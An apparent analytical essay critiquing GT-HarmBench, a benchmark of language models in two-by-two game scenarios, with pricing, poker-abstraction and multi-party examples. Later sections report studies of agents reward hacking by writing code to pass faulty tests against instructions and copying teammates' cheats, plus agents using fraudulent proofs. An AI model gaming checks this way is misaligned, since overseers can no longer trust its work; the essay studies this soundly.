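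None of this supports the representation claim, that the game has the same structure as the real situation. The annotators never saw the repository entries. To test the claim, they would have had to read an entry on its own and say which game it describes, with "none" and "can't tell" among the answers. The screening model found three games per entry, so I would expect much lower agreement on that test.

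The filter also makes the stories clearer than the risks they came from. It removed scenarios whose game was unclear, so the annotators sorted only the ones that remained. This makes sense for a test, since ambiguous items are hard to score. But the parties to a real conflict may not know whether they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, and testers also want to know how a system behaves when the game is unclear.

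The evidence on what the scores measure is mixed. Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five times on 278 scenarios, and on average 92 per cent of the five results matched the most common one. This gives some support for a stable disposition, at least when the wording stays the same. They also had a model search 2,666 samples of the tested models' reasoning for signs that those models had recognised the test, and it flagged nine. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and for half of the models the search covered only summaries of the reasoning.

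The results for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, suggest that a high score does not necessarily reflect strategic skill. It named the right game in only 11 per cent of cases, worse than random guessing among the six games. Yet it reached the best joint outcome 76 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-5.2, which recognised 96 per cent of the games. A habit of picking the kinder-sounding option would explain Llama's results, but that habit might not lead to good outcomes in a deployment where the harmful option sounds harmless.

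*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends grounding measures in deployment and estimating risk by multiplying severity by likelihood. GT-HarmBench's failure rate of 39 per cent, by contrast, gives an arms race the same weight as a badly run drug trial and includes no estimate of how often anyone faces these choices or follows a model's advice.

### Why all the games are symmetric

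In all six games the two players face the same situation, and Cobben and colleagues corrected 24 payoff tables so that every scenario fits this pattern. They use symmetric games partly because symmetry puts both players' payoffs on a common scale, so a tester can add them up to find the best joint outcome. They also see symmetric games as a foundation for harder ones. In an earlier version of the paper, they point out that a model that does badly in an asymmetric game may have reasoned badly or confused the two roles. They expect their findings to carry over to asymmetric versions of the same dilemmas, such as a race in which one side is ahead.

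That expectation is reasonable for a lopsided race, but much less so for a regulator and a firm, which is Cobben and colleagues' own example. Suppose the regulator can inspect or stay away, and the firm can comply or cut corners. The firm wants to cut corners only if no inspector is coming. The regulator wants to inspect only if the firm is cutting corners, since inspections cost money. If the firm complies, the regulator stops inspecting. The firm then cuts corners, the regulator starts inspecting again, and the firm goes back to complying. In every cell one side wants to switch, so there is no equilibrium unless the players randomise.

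No symmetric two-by-two game can have this structure. If mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, then T > R. If mutual defection is not one either, then S > P. Then one player defecting while the other cooperates is an equilibrium, because the defector would lose by switching (T > R) and so would the cooperator (S > P). All 18 tie-free games without an equilibrium are therefore asymmetric, so a benchmark of symmetric games excludes them all.

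These games involve evasion and detection, and they come up wherever one party monitors another. Amazon's attempts to spot shopping agents that don't identify themselves may be an example. A model's cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma does little to predict how often it would cut corners when inspections are rare. Adding such games would also require a new way of scoring, because a regulator's payoff and a firm's profit have no obvious common scale. The symmetric scenarios have one because GPT-5.1's template provided it.

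### The case for using them anyway

Cobben and colleagues argue that richer games are too numerous to list, whereas six small families let researchers compare models and scenarios on the same terms. Researchers could also test remedies, such as contracts and mediators, on the same set of scenarios. This is an advantage over elaborate simulations that each have their own rules. Cobben and colleagues add that a repeated conflict is made up of single rounds, so the payoff table already contains the tension between private and joint gain.

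The paper lists repeated play and incomplete information as regimes that the benchmark does not capture, and *The Multi-Agent Minefield* acknowledges that real conflicts can involve hidden information, long time horizons and thousands of players.

The best argument from Cobben and colleagues is that failures in these games are informative because the story lays out every consequence. A model that can't find the best joint outcome there seems unlikely to do better when it has to work out the consequences itself. This argument applies to failures of understanding, such as overlooking that both sides would gain from restraint, but not to a model that understands the game and defects because it will never meet the other player again. They note that reputation and reciprocity can sustain cooperation in repeated play, so the same model might cooperate with a rival it deals with every day. Such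 a model may fail more often in the one-round game than in deployment.

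## Reducing a range of actions to two

In GT-HarmBench's "Unemployment" scenario, two companies automate their clients' jobs either gradually or as fast as possible. A real company could choose any speed in between, just as a German petrol station can set any price. To fit such a conflict into a two-by-two table, a modeller has to keep two actions for each player and drop the rest. Which two the modeller keeps can determine which game the table represents.

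### One market, four games

Two pricing agents compete in an invented market. An agent that charges p while its rival charges r sells 12 − 2p + r units. The units cost nothing to supply, so the agent's profit is p(12 − 2p + r).

For any given r, profit is highest at p = (12 + r)/4. If each agent sets its best price against the other, both charge 4 and earn 32, which is the Nash equilibrium. If both charge the same price, each earns p(12 − p), which peaks at 36 when p = 6. Both agents would therefore gain by moving together from 4 to 6, but an agent whose rival charges 6 can earn 40.5 by charging 4.5.

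A modeller might keep only two prices and count the higher one as cooperation. The table gives one agent's profits for four possible pairs of prices.

| Prices kept | T (low against high) | R (both high) | P (both low) | S (high against low) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 40 | 36 | 32 | 24 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 2 and 6 | 28 | 36 | 20 | 12 | Stag Hunt |
| 3 and 4 | 30 | 32 | 27 | 28 | No Conflict |
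| 6 and 8 | 48 | 32 | 36 | 16 | Deadlock |

The customers and costs are the same in every row, but an agent that always charges 4 defects every time in the first game and cooperates every time in the third. A price of 6 counts as cooperation in the first game and defection in the fourth, although it is the best joint price in both.

The Stag Hunt is the most misleading of the four. Two agents who trust each other can settle on 6 and have no reason to leave only because the modeller removed the prices that would tempt them. If the modeller puts 4 back alongside 2 and 6, 4 is the best of the three prices whatever the rival does. It earns 24, 32 and 40 against rival prices of 2, 4 and 6, while a price of 2 earns 20, 24 and 28 and a price of 6 earns 12, 24 and 36. The automation story also uses two extremes, "gradually" and "as fast as possible", and gives no payoffs for the speeds between them,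 so nobody can check whether a middle option would change that game.

### Which pairs give which game

Call the higher price H and the lower one L. Against a rival price r, the higher price earns more if

H(12 − 2H + r) > L(12 − 2L + r).

Collecting terms gives (H − L)(12 + r) > 2(H − L)(H + L). Dividing by H − L, which is positive, shows that **H beats L when 12 + r > 2(H + L)**.

In a two-price game, r is either H or L. Putting each into the rule, and using the fact that both agents prefer joint high prices to joint low ones when H + L < 12, sorts every pair without ties:

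- If 2H + L < 12, the high price is dominant and the game is No Conflict.
- If H + 2L < 12 < 2H + L, each agent wants to match the other and the game is a Stag Hunt.
- If H + 2L > 12 and H + L < 12, the low price is dominant and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- If H + L > 12, the low price is dominant and the game is a Deadlock.

There are 15 pairs of whole-number prices from 1 to 6. Seven give No Conflict, three give a Stag Hunt, three give a Prisoner's Dilemma, and two contain ties. Modellers don't pick prices at random, so these counts are weak evidence of how often they go wrong. But a market in which sellers are tempted to undercut each other clearly doesn't reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma by default. A small change in price can also change the game. With 6 as the high price, a low price of 3.1 gives a Prisoner's Dilemma and 2.9 gives a Stag Hunt.

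### What the reduction keeps

None of these pairs of prices gives Chicken, and no other pair would. The gain from charging H instead of L is (H − L)(12 + r − 2(H + L)), which grows by H − L for each increase of 1 in the rival's price r, so a higher rival price always makes H more attractive. Chicken needs the opposite, since each driver wants to swerve only if the other goes straight. The argument still works if the two agents have different pairs of prices, so it also rules out games like the one between the regulator and the firm, where one side always wants to switch.

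Economists call choices with this property strategic complements. Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, define them by how a change in one player's choice affects the other's marginal payoff, meaning what the other gains from a small increase in their own choice. If the effect is positive, the choices are strategic complements, and if it is negative they are strategic substitutes. (The goods themselves can still be substitutes in the everyday sense, as they are here, where customers switch to the cheaper seller.)

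Changing what the sellers choose can reverse the effect. Suppose each agent decides how many units to bring to market, and prices then adjust until everything sells. When the same demand equations are solved for price, an agent that brings q units while its rival brings s gets a price of 12 − (2q + s)/3. If the modeller keeps only the quantities 4 and 10, the profits are as follows.

| | Rival sells 4 | Rival sells 10 |
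|---|---|---|
| **Sell 4** | 32, 32 | 24, 40 |
| **Sell 10** | 40, 24 | 20, 20 |

This is Chicken, with T = 40, R = 32, S = 24 and P = 20. Its payoffs differ from those of the Prisoner's Dilemma above only when both agents choose the same action, because an agent charging 4 against a rival's 6 sells 10 units while the rival sells 4. Quantities are strategic substitutes, meaning that a rival's extra output makes raising one's own output less attractive. Some pairs of quantities, such as 6 and 7, still give a Prisoner's Dilemma, but none gives a Stag Hunt.

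So a modeller who knows whether the choices are complements or substitutes can rule out some games before putting in any numbers. Knowing that firms compete on price isn't enough to tell which they are, because either type can arise with prices or with quantities (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985, *Multimarket Oligopoly*). Price competition with linear demand, as in this market, gives complements, and so does quantity competition when demand has constant elasticity (a 1 per cent change in price always changes sales by the same percentage).

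It can also be unclear which variable the firms are choosing. Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, analyse firms that first choose how much to produce and then compete on price once production is public. Under mild assumptions about demand, the result is what economists expect when firms compete on quantity. An observer who saw only the price-setting stage would pick the wrong model. Singh and Vives (1984), in *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly*, show that two sellers of substitute goods would both commit to a quantity if they could commit to either a price or a quantity. In the invented market, each agent's equilibrium profit is 34.56 when they compete on quantity and 32 when they compete on price.

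### Steps that a two-action game leaves out

With a full range of prices, an agent can answer a rival's price increase with a smaller one. If one agent raises its price from 4 to 4.4, the other's best reply is 4.1, and both then earn slightly more than 32. If the only prices allowed are 4 and 6, the best reply to a rival's increase is to stay at 4.

Potters and Suetens tested whether this matters to people. Fixed pairs of subjects played a repeated game with a known end, choosing from a range of numbers with neutral labels. Some played a version with complements and others a version with substitutes. The researchers matched the versions on the equilibrium payoff, the payoff for full cooperation and the most a player could get by defecting against a full cooperator. A player who cooperated alone lost more under complements. Subjects still cooperated significantly more in that version, mainly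 because of differences among pairs that never reached full cooperation. Comparing T, R, P and S would have wrongly predicted less cooperation under complements.

This advantage of complements may depend on the setting. *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (Mermer, Müller and Suetens, 2021) reports a similar comparison in which first-round choices were more cooperative under substitutes, where cooperating is less risky. The difference then faded because players under complements were more inclined to follow a partner's cooperative moves. Both experiments suggest that people respond to the slope between the two actions as well as to the four payoffs in the table.

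The number of options can change behaviour. In Gangadharan and Nikiforakis (2009), *Does the size of the action set matter for cooperation?*, players decided how much to contribute to a shared fund, and groups of four cooperated more when they had fewer amounts to choose from. If AI agents react the same way, a two-action test would overstate their cooperation, but this experiment doesn't show whether they do.

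### How computer scientists shrink games

Computer scientists have a more developed theory of this kind of reduction because they need it to write poker programs. In no-limit poker, players can bet any number of chips they hold. *Automated Action Abstraction of Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games* reports that one two-player version has about 10^71 states, far too many to solve directly. Researchers therefore solve a smaller game and use its solution to play the full one.

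Researchers shrink a game in two main ways. Information abstraction merges situations, so that a program plays a pair of kings and a pair of aces identically, for example. Action abstraction keeps only some of the moves, such as a bet equal to the pot and a bet of all one's chips. Keeping only the prices 4 and 6 is an action abstraction. According to *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018), merging situations without loss let researchers solve Rhode Island Hold'em, a poker game whose tree has 3.1 billion nodes. Most large games need reductions that lose something.

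Sandholm and Singh (2012), in *Lossy Stochastic Game Abstraction with Bounds*, set a limit on that loss. Their method assigns each action in the full game to one of the actions kept in the small game. For a game with a single round, let ε be the largest gap between a payoff in the full game and the corresponding payoff in the small game. If the players carry an equilibrium of the small game over to the full one, no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating alone. The limit is 2ε because, in the small game, the payoff from staying may be up to ε too high and the payoff from deviating up to ε too low.

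This guarantee can be very weak when only two actions remain. Suppose prices in the invented market can range from 3 to 7, and the modeller treats those below 5 as 4 and the rest as 6. The largest gap occurs when an agent charges 7 against a rival's 3. The agent earns 7, but the small game assigns it 24, so ε = 17. The bound therefore allows a gain of 34 from deviating, which is more than the 32 that each agent earns at equilibrium. When both charge 4, neither can actually gain by deviating.

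Kroer and Sandholm (2015), in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, worked out which actions to keep when players can choose any value in a range. If payoffs change at a limited rate as the action changes, even spacing gives the smallest error bound. With two actions, those are the points one quarter and three quarters of the way along the range. A range of 3 to 7 gives 4 and 6, a range of 0 to 8 gives 2 and 6, and a range of 2.5 to 4.5 gives 3 and 4. The same rule produces a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a game with no conflict, depending on where the modeller thinks the range starts and ends.

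Poker programmers don't follow the rule. Kroer and Sandholm describe one program that could bet 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 or 5 times the pot, or go all-in, so the gaps widen as the bets grow. They suggest that poker may not meet the conditions of their theorem, since a small bet leaves room for later raises that a large one rules out.

### When more actions make the answer worse

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, showed that adding actions to a simplified game can make the resulting strategy worse in the full game. They used a poker game with six cards, small enough to solve exactly, in which each player starts with 12 chips and can choose from 12 bet sizes. They computed strategies in versions with fewer bet sizes and measured each strategy's exploitability in the full game, which is how much more an opponent who knows the strategy can win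 than they could against perfect play. The figures below are in thousandths of a chip per hand.

| Bet sizes kept | Both players restricted | Opponent unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 | 5.7 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 | 2.8 |
| Pot, double pot, all-in | 255.4 | 0.4 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | 185.4 | 2.8 |
| Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | 94.0 | 0.4 |

When both players were restricted, adding a pot-sized bet to the all-in bet made the strategy over 50 per cent more exploitable. The largest set of bets produced the least exploitable strategy, but adding bets did not always help. These small games can have several equilibria, and the researchers computed only one for each set of bets, so the choice of equilibrium may explain part of the pattern. It can't explain every such reversal, because in a similar test that merged cards, even the least exploitable equilibrium of a finer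 game was more exploitable (357.7) than the one they found in a coarser game (272.2).

Sandholm and Singh give a simple example of how this happens. An attacker strikes location A or B, and a defender guards A, guards B or stands between them. Standing between them always gives a draw and is an equilibrium strategy for the defender. If the modeller drops the attacker's option to strike B, the defender's best choice is to guard A, which is disastrous against a real attacker, who can still strike B. If the modeller also drops the defender's option to guard A, the defender stands in the middle, which is safe. The larger of the two reduced games produces the worse strategy because it lets the defender exploit a weakness that the real attacker doesn't have.

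Waugh and colleagues proved that if the opponent keeps every action, giving the player more options never makes the resulting strategy more exploitable, as the right-hand column illustrates. The proof covers only games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and solving a game with an unrestricted opponent usually takes too much computation. Programmers therefore often restrict both sides, and *Signal Observation Models and Historical Information Integration in Poker Hand Abstraction* (2024) warns that this can still produce the same reversals.

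Abstraction has nevertheless worked very well in poker. Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, note that the program Libratus used it to beat four top professionals, although Libratus also refined its simplified game during play. They still describe abstraction as poorly understood. Poker programmers can measure their mistakes by playing the full game, whose rules they know exactly, but someone who models an arms race has no full game to test against.

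### Choosing two actions defensibly

A modeller should first establish what the parties control and over what range. In the invented market, having the parties set quantities instead of prices made Chicken possible, and moving the ends of the price range changed which game resulted from evenly spaced prices.

The next step is to check whether any agent would deviate from the small game's equilibria if it could choose from the full range of actions. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) applies the same idea to card games, judging a grouping by computing the best possible response in the unreduced game. The 2-and-6 Stag Hunt fails this check because an agent can gain 4.5 by leaving either of its pure-strategy equilibria. The 3-and-4 game passes, since both agents charge 4, but it omits the price of 6, at which both would earn more. A table meant to test cooperation has to keep both the equilibrium and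 the best joint outcome, and of the four pairs above, only 4 and 6 does so.

But you have to solve the full market to know that 4 and 6 are the right prices. Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games*, describe the same circular problem in large games, where it is hard to know which actions to keep without solving the game and infeasible to solve it without dropping some. They address this by adding actions while solving. Sandholm and Singh proved that finding the best reduction is NP-complete (no known method solves every case quickly) for two players and a single round, though they add that the cases people meet in practice may still be easy.

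For most real conflicts, a modeller can at least try several plausible pairs of actions, add a middle option to each and report how often the type of game changes. If it changes often, the modeller has little basis for calling the conflict a Prisoner's Dilemma. Estimating the payoffs from simulations would reduce the guesswork.

A tester who wants to predict how a model will behave should also test it with both the two-price menu and the full range of prices. A model might choose 6 when offered only 4 and 6, and so score as fully cooperative, but charge 5.5 when it can set any price. It would then take some of its rival's customers and earn 38.5 if the rival stayed at 6.

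## Reducing many parties to two

A German petrol station competes with several neighbours, and drivers and software suppliers also have a stake in its prices. A two-player table leaves out most of these parties. Cobben and colleagues suggest reading such a table as a "pairwise slice" of the larger conflict, the game between two parties while everyone else's choices stay fixed. They expect their findings to carry over to many-player versions of the same dilemmas, because these keep the tension between private and joint gain. This is true of some conflicts, but in others no pair of parties would gain by cooperating, even though the whole group would gain a lot.

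### Coalitions

Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to any number of players. Each player either contributes or holds back. Holding back is better for each player whatever the others do, but every player does better when more of the others contribute. The threshold k is the size of the smallest group whose members gain by contributing together even if nobody else joins them.

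Suppose ten companies use AI purchasing agents, and each agent can vet one supplier and share the result. Vetting costs the agent's company 1 and is worth 0.3 to each of the ten companies, including its own. A company therefore loses 0.7 when its agent vets a supplier, whatever the others do. If m agents vet suppliers, each of their companies ends up with 0.3m − 1, and each free-rider ends up with 0.3m.

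| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – |

Four contributors gain even if the other six free-ride, and three do not, so k = 4.

If any two of the ten contribute while the others' choices stay fixed, each puts in 1 and gets 0.6 back, so both are worse off than if neither had contributed. In the notation for two-player games, T = 0.3, P = 0, R = −0.4 and S = −0.7, which is a Deadlock. Contributions from the other eight add the same amount to all four payoffs and don't change the order. All 45 pairs are therefore in a Deadlock, and a tester who examined them one by one would conclude that cooperation is pointless, although each party would earn 2 if all ten contributed. Examining pairs would work if each contribution were worth between 0.5 and 1 to every party, because two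 contributors would then get back more than they put in and the pair would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Schelling also asked what happens when players form two equal blocs and each bloc makes one choice for all its members. Depending on the payoffs, the blocs can be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Chicken or a game with no conflict. With the numbers above, two blocs of three are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the other four companies hold back (T = 0.9, R = 0.8, P = 0, S = −0.1). Two blocs of five have no conflict, since each bloc gains by contributing whatever the other does. To build a two-by-two table, a modeller therefore has to know how many agents act together, as well as the cost and benefit of each contribution.

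A coalition of four is also fragile, because a member that leaves while the other three stay gets 0.9 instead of 0.2. The companies could remove this temptation with a contract that binds only once four have signed, because a company that pulled out would then get nothing. But every company would still rather be one of the six outsiders, who get 1.2 each, so they may all wait for others to sign. A two-player test of contracts can't reproduce this because it has no outsiders.

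New arrivals don't always affect the threshold the same way. Schelling compares shipowners who share the cost of a lighthouse with whalers who agree to limit their catch. A fixed number of shipowners can cover the cost however many others use the light for free. The number of whalers outside the agreement matters more, because enough of them can make restraint useless for the rest. German petrol stations look more like the whalers, since margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if every station adopted the pricing software.

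### People affected by the outcome

Schelling warns that when a group succeeds in organising itself, the result may be bad for everyone else, and his examples include "conspirators organizing a monopoly". The invented market with two pricing agents shows how large the harm can be. An agent that charges p while its rival charges r sells 12 − 2p + r units, and charging 6 instead of 4 counts as cooperating with the rival.

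Buyers' surplus is the most that buyers would have paid for their purchases minus what they did pay. If both agents charge p, buyers purchase 2(12 − p) units in total, and none at a price of 12. The surplus is the area of the triangle between this demand line and the price p, which is ½ × (12 − p) × 2(12 − p), or (12 − p)². The middle row of the table uses the same demand but needs a slightly longer calculation.

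| Prices | Joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| 4 and 6 | 64 | 52 | 116 |
| 6 and 6 | 72 | 36 | 108 |

When both agents move from 4 to 6, they gain 8 between them and buyers lose 28. Adding up only the two agents' payoffs would make 6 and 6 look like the best outcome, although it is the worst when buyers are included.

Changing how the test combines the two payoffs doesn't account for anyone outside the game, because all three measures that Cobben and colleagues tried count only the players. Besides the original measure, they scored outcomes by the worse-off player's payoff and by a measure that balances total gain against equality. The three measures agree in 90 per cent of scenarios.

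A remedy that helps the players can also harm outsiders. Cobben and colleagues told the models that a trusted mediator had privately recommended the jointly best action, which raised the success rate by 31 points, more than any other remedy did. A program that gave this kind of advice to two competing landlords would be doing what plaintiffs accuse RealPage of doing.

Testers can partly repair this without adding a player by writing a third number in each cell for the people affected. They would have to decide who those people are and how much their losses count. The game would still leave out any response from outsiders, such as the German government's change to the pricing rules.

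### The layers behind each player

Even in a dispute between two companies, it can be unclear who the players are. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiations as two-level games. Negotiators bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each side's constituents decide whether to accept the result. A side's win-set is the set of agreements its constituents would accept, and a deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

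Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn economic summit. West Germany promised extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1 per cent of its national product, the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. Putnam argues that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. A table with one row of preferences for "Germany" would leave out these minorities. Putnam recommends treating the state as a plural, "the state, they".

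An AI agent's side also includes several parties. A developer trains the model, a deployer builds a product with it, a user gives it a task, and the model chooses what to do next. The user may want the lowest price, the deployer a commission, and the developer a model that follows its usage rules. Any of the four could be the row player, each with different payoffs.

Suppose a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent negotiate a price that managers on both sides have to approve. The supplier's managers accept any price of at least 80, and the buyer's managers accept any price up to 100. If the buyer's managers lower their limit to 85, the price has to fall between 80 and 85. The buyer's smaller win-set, the range of deals its managers would approve, has helped it, as Putnam's theory predicts. If the buyer's managers lower the limit to 75, no deal is possible, however willing the two agents are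 to compromise.

The agents may not know these limits. If they agree on 90 and the buyer's managers then refuse to pay, the supplier sees a broken promise. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, and distinguishes it from the voluntary kind in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player breaks a promise because it benefits from doing so. Choosing a more cooperative model could reduce voluntary defection, but the model can't make the managers approve a deal. It might even make involuntary defection more common by promising more than the managers will accept.

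Putnam calls the two-level game a metaphor and leaves most of the formal analysis to later work, so it suggests questions for a modeller but doesn't supply payoffs. A two-player table can still be adequate if one layer makes the decision alone, or if all the layers have the same preferences. Putnam also starts by assuming that the negotiator has no preferences of their own. A test of a language model should also check whether this assumption holds for the model.

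### When both sides run the same model

Two rival companies may rent the same model from one developer. Each copy has its own instructions and information, so the copies can act differently. But if they get mirror-image prompts and the model always answers such prompts in the same way, two of the four cells in a symmetric game can't occur. The outcome of a Prisoner's Dilemma is then either mutual cooperation (R) or mutual defection (P). A developer who trains the model to cooperate secures R for both companies, which is welcome in an arms race but amounts to price-fixing in the two-seller market. In Chicken and Battle of the Sexes, identical choices rule out both equilibria that don't involve randomising, because each requires one side to yield and the other not to.

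Tests in self-play can therefore give a misleading picture of cross-play, where a model meets a different one. Cobben and colleagues found that, on average, models reached the best joint outcome in 63 per cent of cases in self-play and 57 per cent in cross-play, excluding answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The rate fell by 13 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 8 in Coordination and 7 in the Stag Hunt. It rose by 6 points in Battle of the Sexes, because different models are less likely to insist on their own favourites at the same time.

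The most cooperative models' scores fell the most. Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 88 to 67 per cent, while Grok 4.1 Fast, which had the lowest self-play score, rose from 35 to 39 per cent.

The models behaved the same way in self-play and cross-play. None was told who it was playing, so Cobben and colleagues could calculate the cross-play scores by recombining answers from the self-play runs. Suppose one model always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and another always defects. In self-play they score 100 and 0 per cent, an average of 50. When they play each other, they never both cooperate. The 6-point gap is a smaller version of the same effect. It gives no evidence of how a model would act if told it was facing a copy of itself, or a rival with a record of defecting.

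### Experiments with many agents

Agents that reason alike can also cause trouble in larger groups. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents decide each round whether to draw on a shared resource, such as power, that could supply only one or two of them. The agents could not communicate. An agent gained a point if it drew when there was room or stayed out when the others caused an overload, and lost a point otherwise. Groups of larger models overloaded the resource 72.5 per cent of the time, and groups of smaller ones 53.8 per cent. Mori and Johnson attribute this to the tendency of agents that reason alike from the same history to move at the same time.

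Mori and Johnson compare these results with agents that draw at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. Such agents would produce overloads in 26 per cent of rounds with three agents and one place, and in 31 per cent with four agents and two places. This comparison is too harsh on the models, which were told to maximise their own scores. If all agents draw with the same probability and none can gain by changing it, overloads occur in 50 per cent of rounds with three agents and about 57 per cent with four. The smaller models were close to these rates. The larger ones did worse, although Mori and Johnson acknowledge that model size was not the only difference between the runs.

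The same rules would be useless with two agents and one place. An agent that stayed out could never score, because the other agent can't overload the resource alone. A two-player game with different payoffs could still represent two copies making the same move at once, as Battle of the Sexes does.

In larger groups, an agent also has to judge how many others will act. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, gave 50 agents based on GPT-5 a choice like whether to attend a conference, which becomes more attractive as more people go. Each agent valued attendance differently and had to predict the turnout at a given price. Economic theory predicts that all the agents will expect the same turnout and be right. Instead, they guessed too low at low prices and too high at high prices, and their guesses stayed far apart.

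Part of this may come from the scale. If the correct answer is 50 out of 50, any error has to be too low, and if it is 0, any error has to be too high. But Liu and colleagues also found that a longer record of earlier rounds brought the forecasts closer together and closer to the theory when turnout had risen or fallen steadily, but not when it had been irregular. With one other player, an agent would only have to predict a yes or a no.

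Group size can itself affect how agents behave. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures how the balance of opinion in groups of 20 to 500 agents affects an agent's choice between two opinions. Across three models, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly in larger groups, while the models' own leanings tended to have less effect. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that agents playing a simple coordination game can develop biases that the individual models lack. The effect of group size was non-linear and differed between models, so a tester can't simply extrapolate from a pair to a group of 200.

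In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads between agents that work together. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once per round. Agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions were to report any task they could not complete and not to write code just to pass the faulty test.

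In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 honest ones. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12 per cent at the end. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

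The gap between 44 and 2 per cent is weaker evidence of contagion than it looks because, apart from the planted cheater, agents were not randomly assigned to cheat. The results also depended heavily on the task. A third of the submissions in the networks were for a second programming problem, and none of the 3,055 agents working on it cheated. Vaid's smaller experiments are more convincing because they varied only what an agent saw. In the model that Vaid also used for the networks, cheating rose from 44 to 96 per cent when the shared record showed one cheat by a teammate marked as accepted.

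That result needs only a cheater and an observer, so it could have been found in a test with two agents, but not in a two-by-two table, where the players choose at the same time and can't copy each other. Testing the effect of warnings takes at least three parties, because one must cheat, another must object and a third must see both. In one experiment without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater, 12 did so after an honest agent had also posted a warning, and 2 after two warnings. Measuring how far cheating spreads over several rounds requires a network.

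All the agents in the networks ran the same model, so the networks are also large-scale self-play. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested separately, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating might spread much less in a network that mixed the two models, but Vaid did not test one. The agents were also teammates with no conflicting interests, so the study is better evidence of how conduct spreads within one side of a conflict than of how rivals treat each other.

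Similar behaviour has appeared in working systems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of research agents that shared a library of accepted mathematical proofs. The library accepted fraudulent proofs automatically, and agents looking for good techniques found those instead. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that it is hard to judge how strongly cheating spreads this way. In one incident, agents probably found a shared message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually open to its suggestions. Vaid avoided this problem in most of the experiments by planting the first cheat, but those experiments can't show how often a first cheat arises in systems that companies use.

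## Removing repetition and communication

German petrol stations compete on price with the same few neighbours every day, but a matrix game gives each station only one choice, which it makes before it sees what its neighbour does. Cobben and colleagues argue that two-by-two games capture the essential strategic structure. A single round contains the tension between private and joint gain. But players who expect to meet again can reward and punish each other, which may make cooperation serve each player's own interest, and players who can talk or sign contracts have other ways to resolve that tension.

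### How long the future has to be

The two pricing agents in the invented market each choose between prices of 4 and 6, with T = 40, R = 36, P = 32 and S = 24. In a single round, charging 4 is dominant. When the game is repeated, each agent weights the next round's profit by δ relative to this round's. The discount factor δ covers both impatience and the chance that there is no next round. It measures the shadow of the future, the weight that expected later dealings have in a present choice.

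Suppose the rival plays a strategy called Grim, charging 6 until the other agent charges 4 and then charging 4 forever. An agent facing this rival has two main options.

- Charging 6 every time earns R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).
- Charging 4 earns T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Rearranged, the condition is

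**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

When the agents can charge only 4 or 6, the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. If they discount only because the market might close, a 50 per cent chance of another round is enough, and such a game lasts just two rounds on average. When the agents can charge any price, the best way to cheat on a rival that charges 6 is to charge 4.5, which earns 40.5, so the threshold rises to 4.5/8.5, or about 0.53.

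The full range of prices also lets impatient agents cooperate a little. For a shared price p between 4 and 6, the threshold is 9(p − 4)/(p + 28), which is 0.27 when p = 5. Two agents with δ = 0.3 could therefore hold the price at 5 and earn 35 each, while in the two-price game they would both charge 4.

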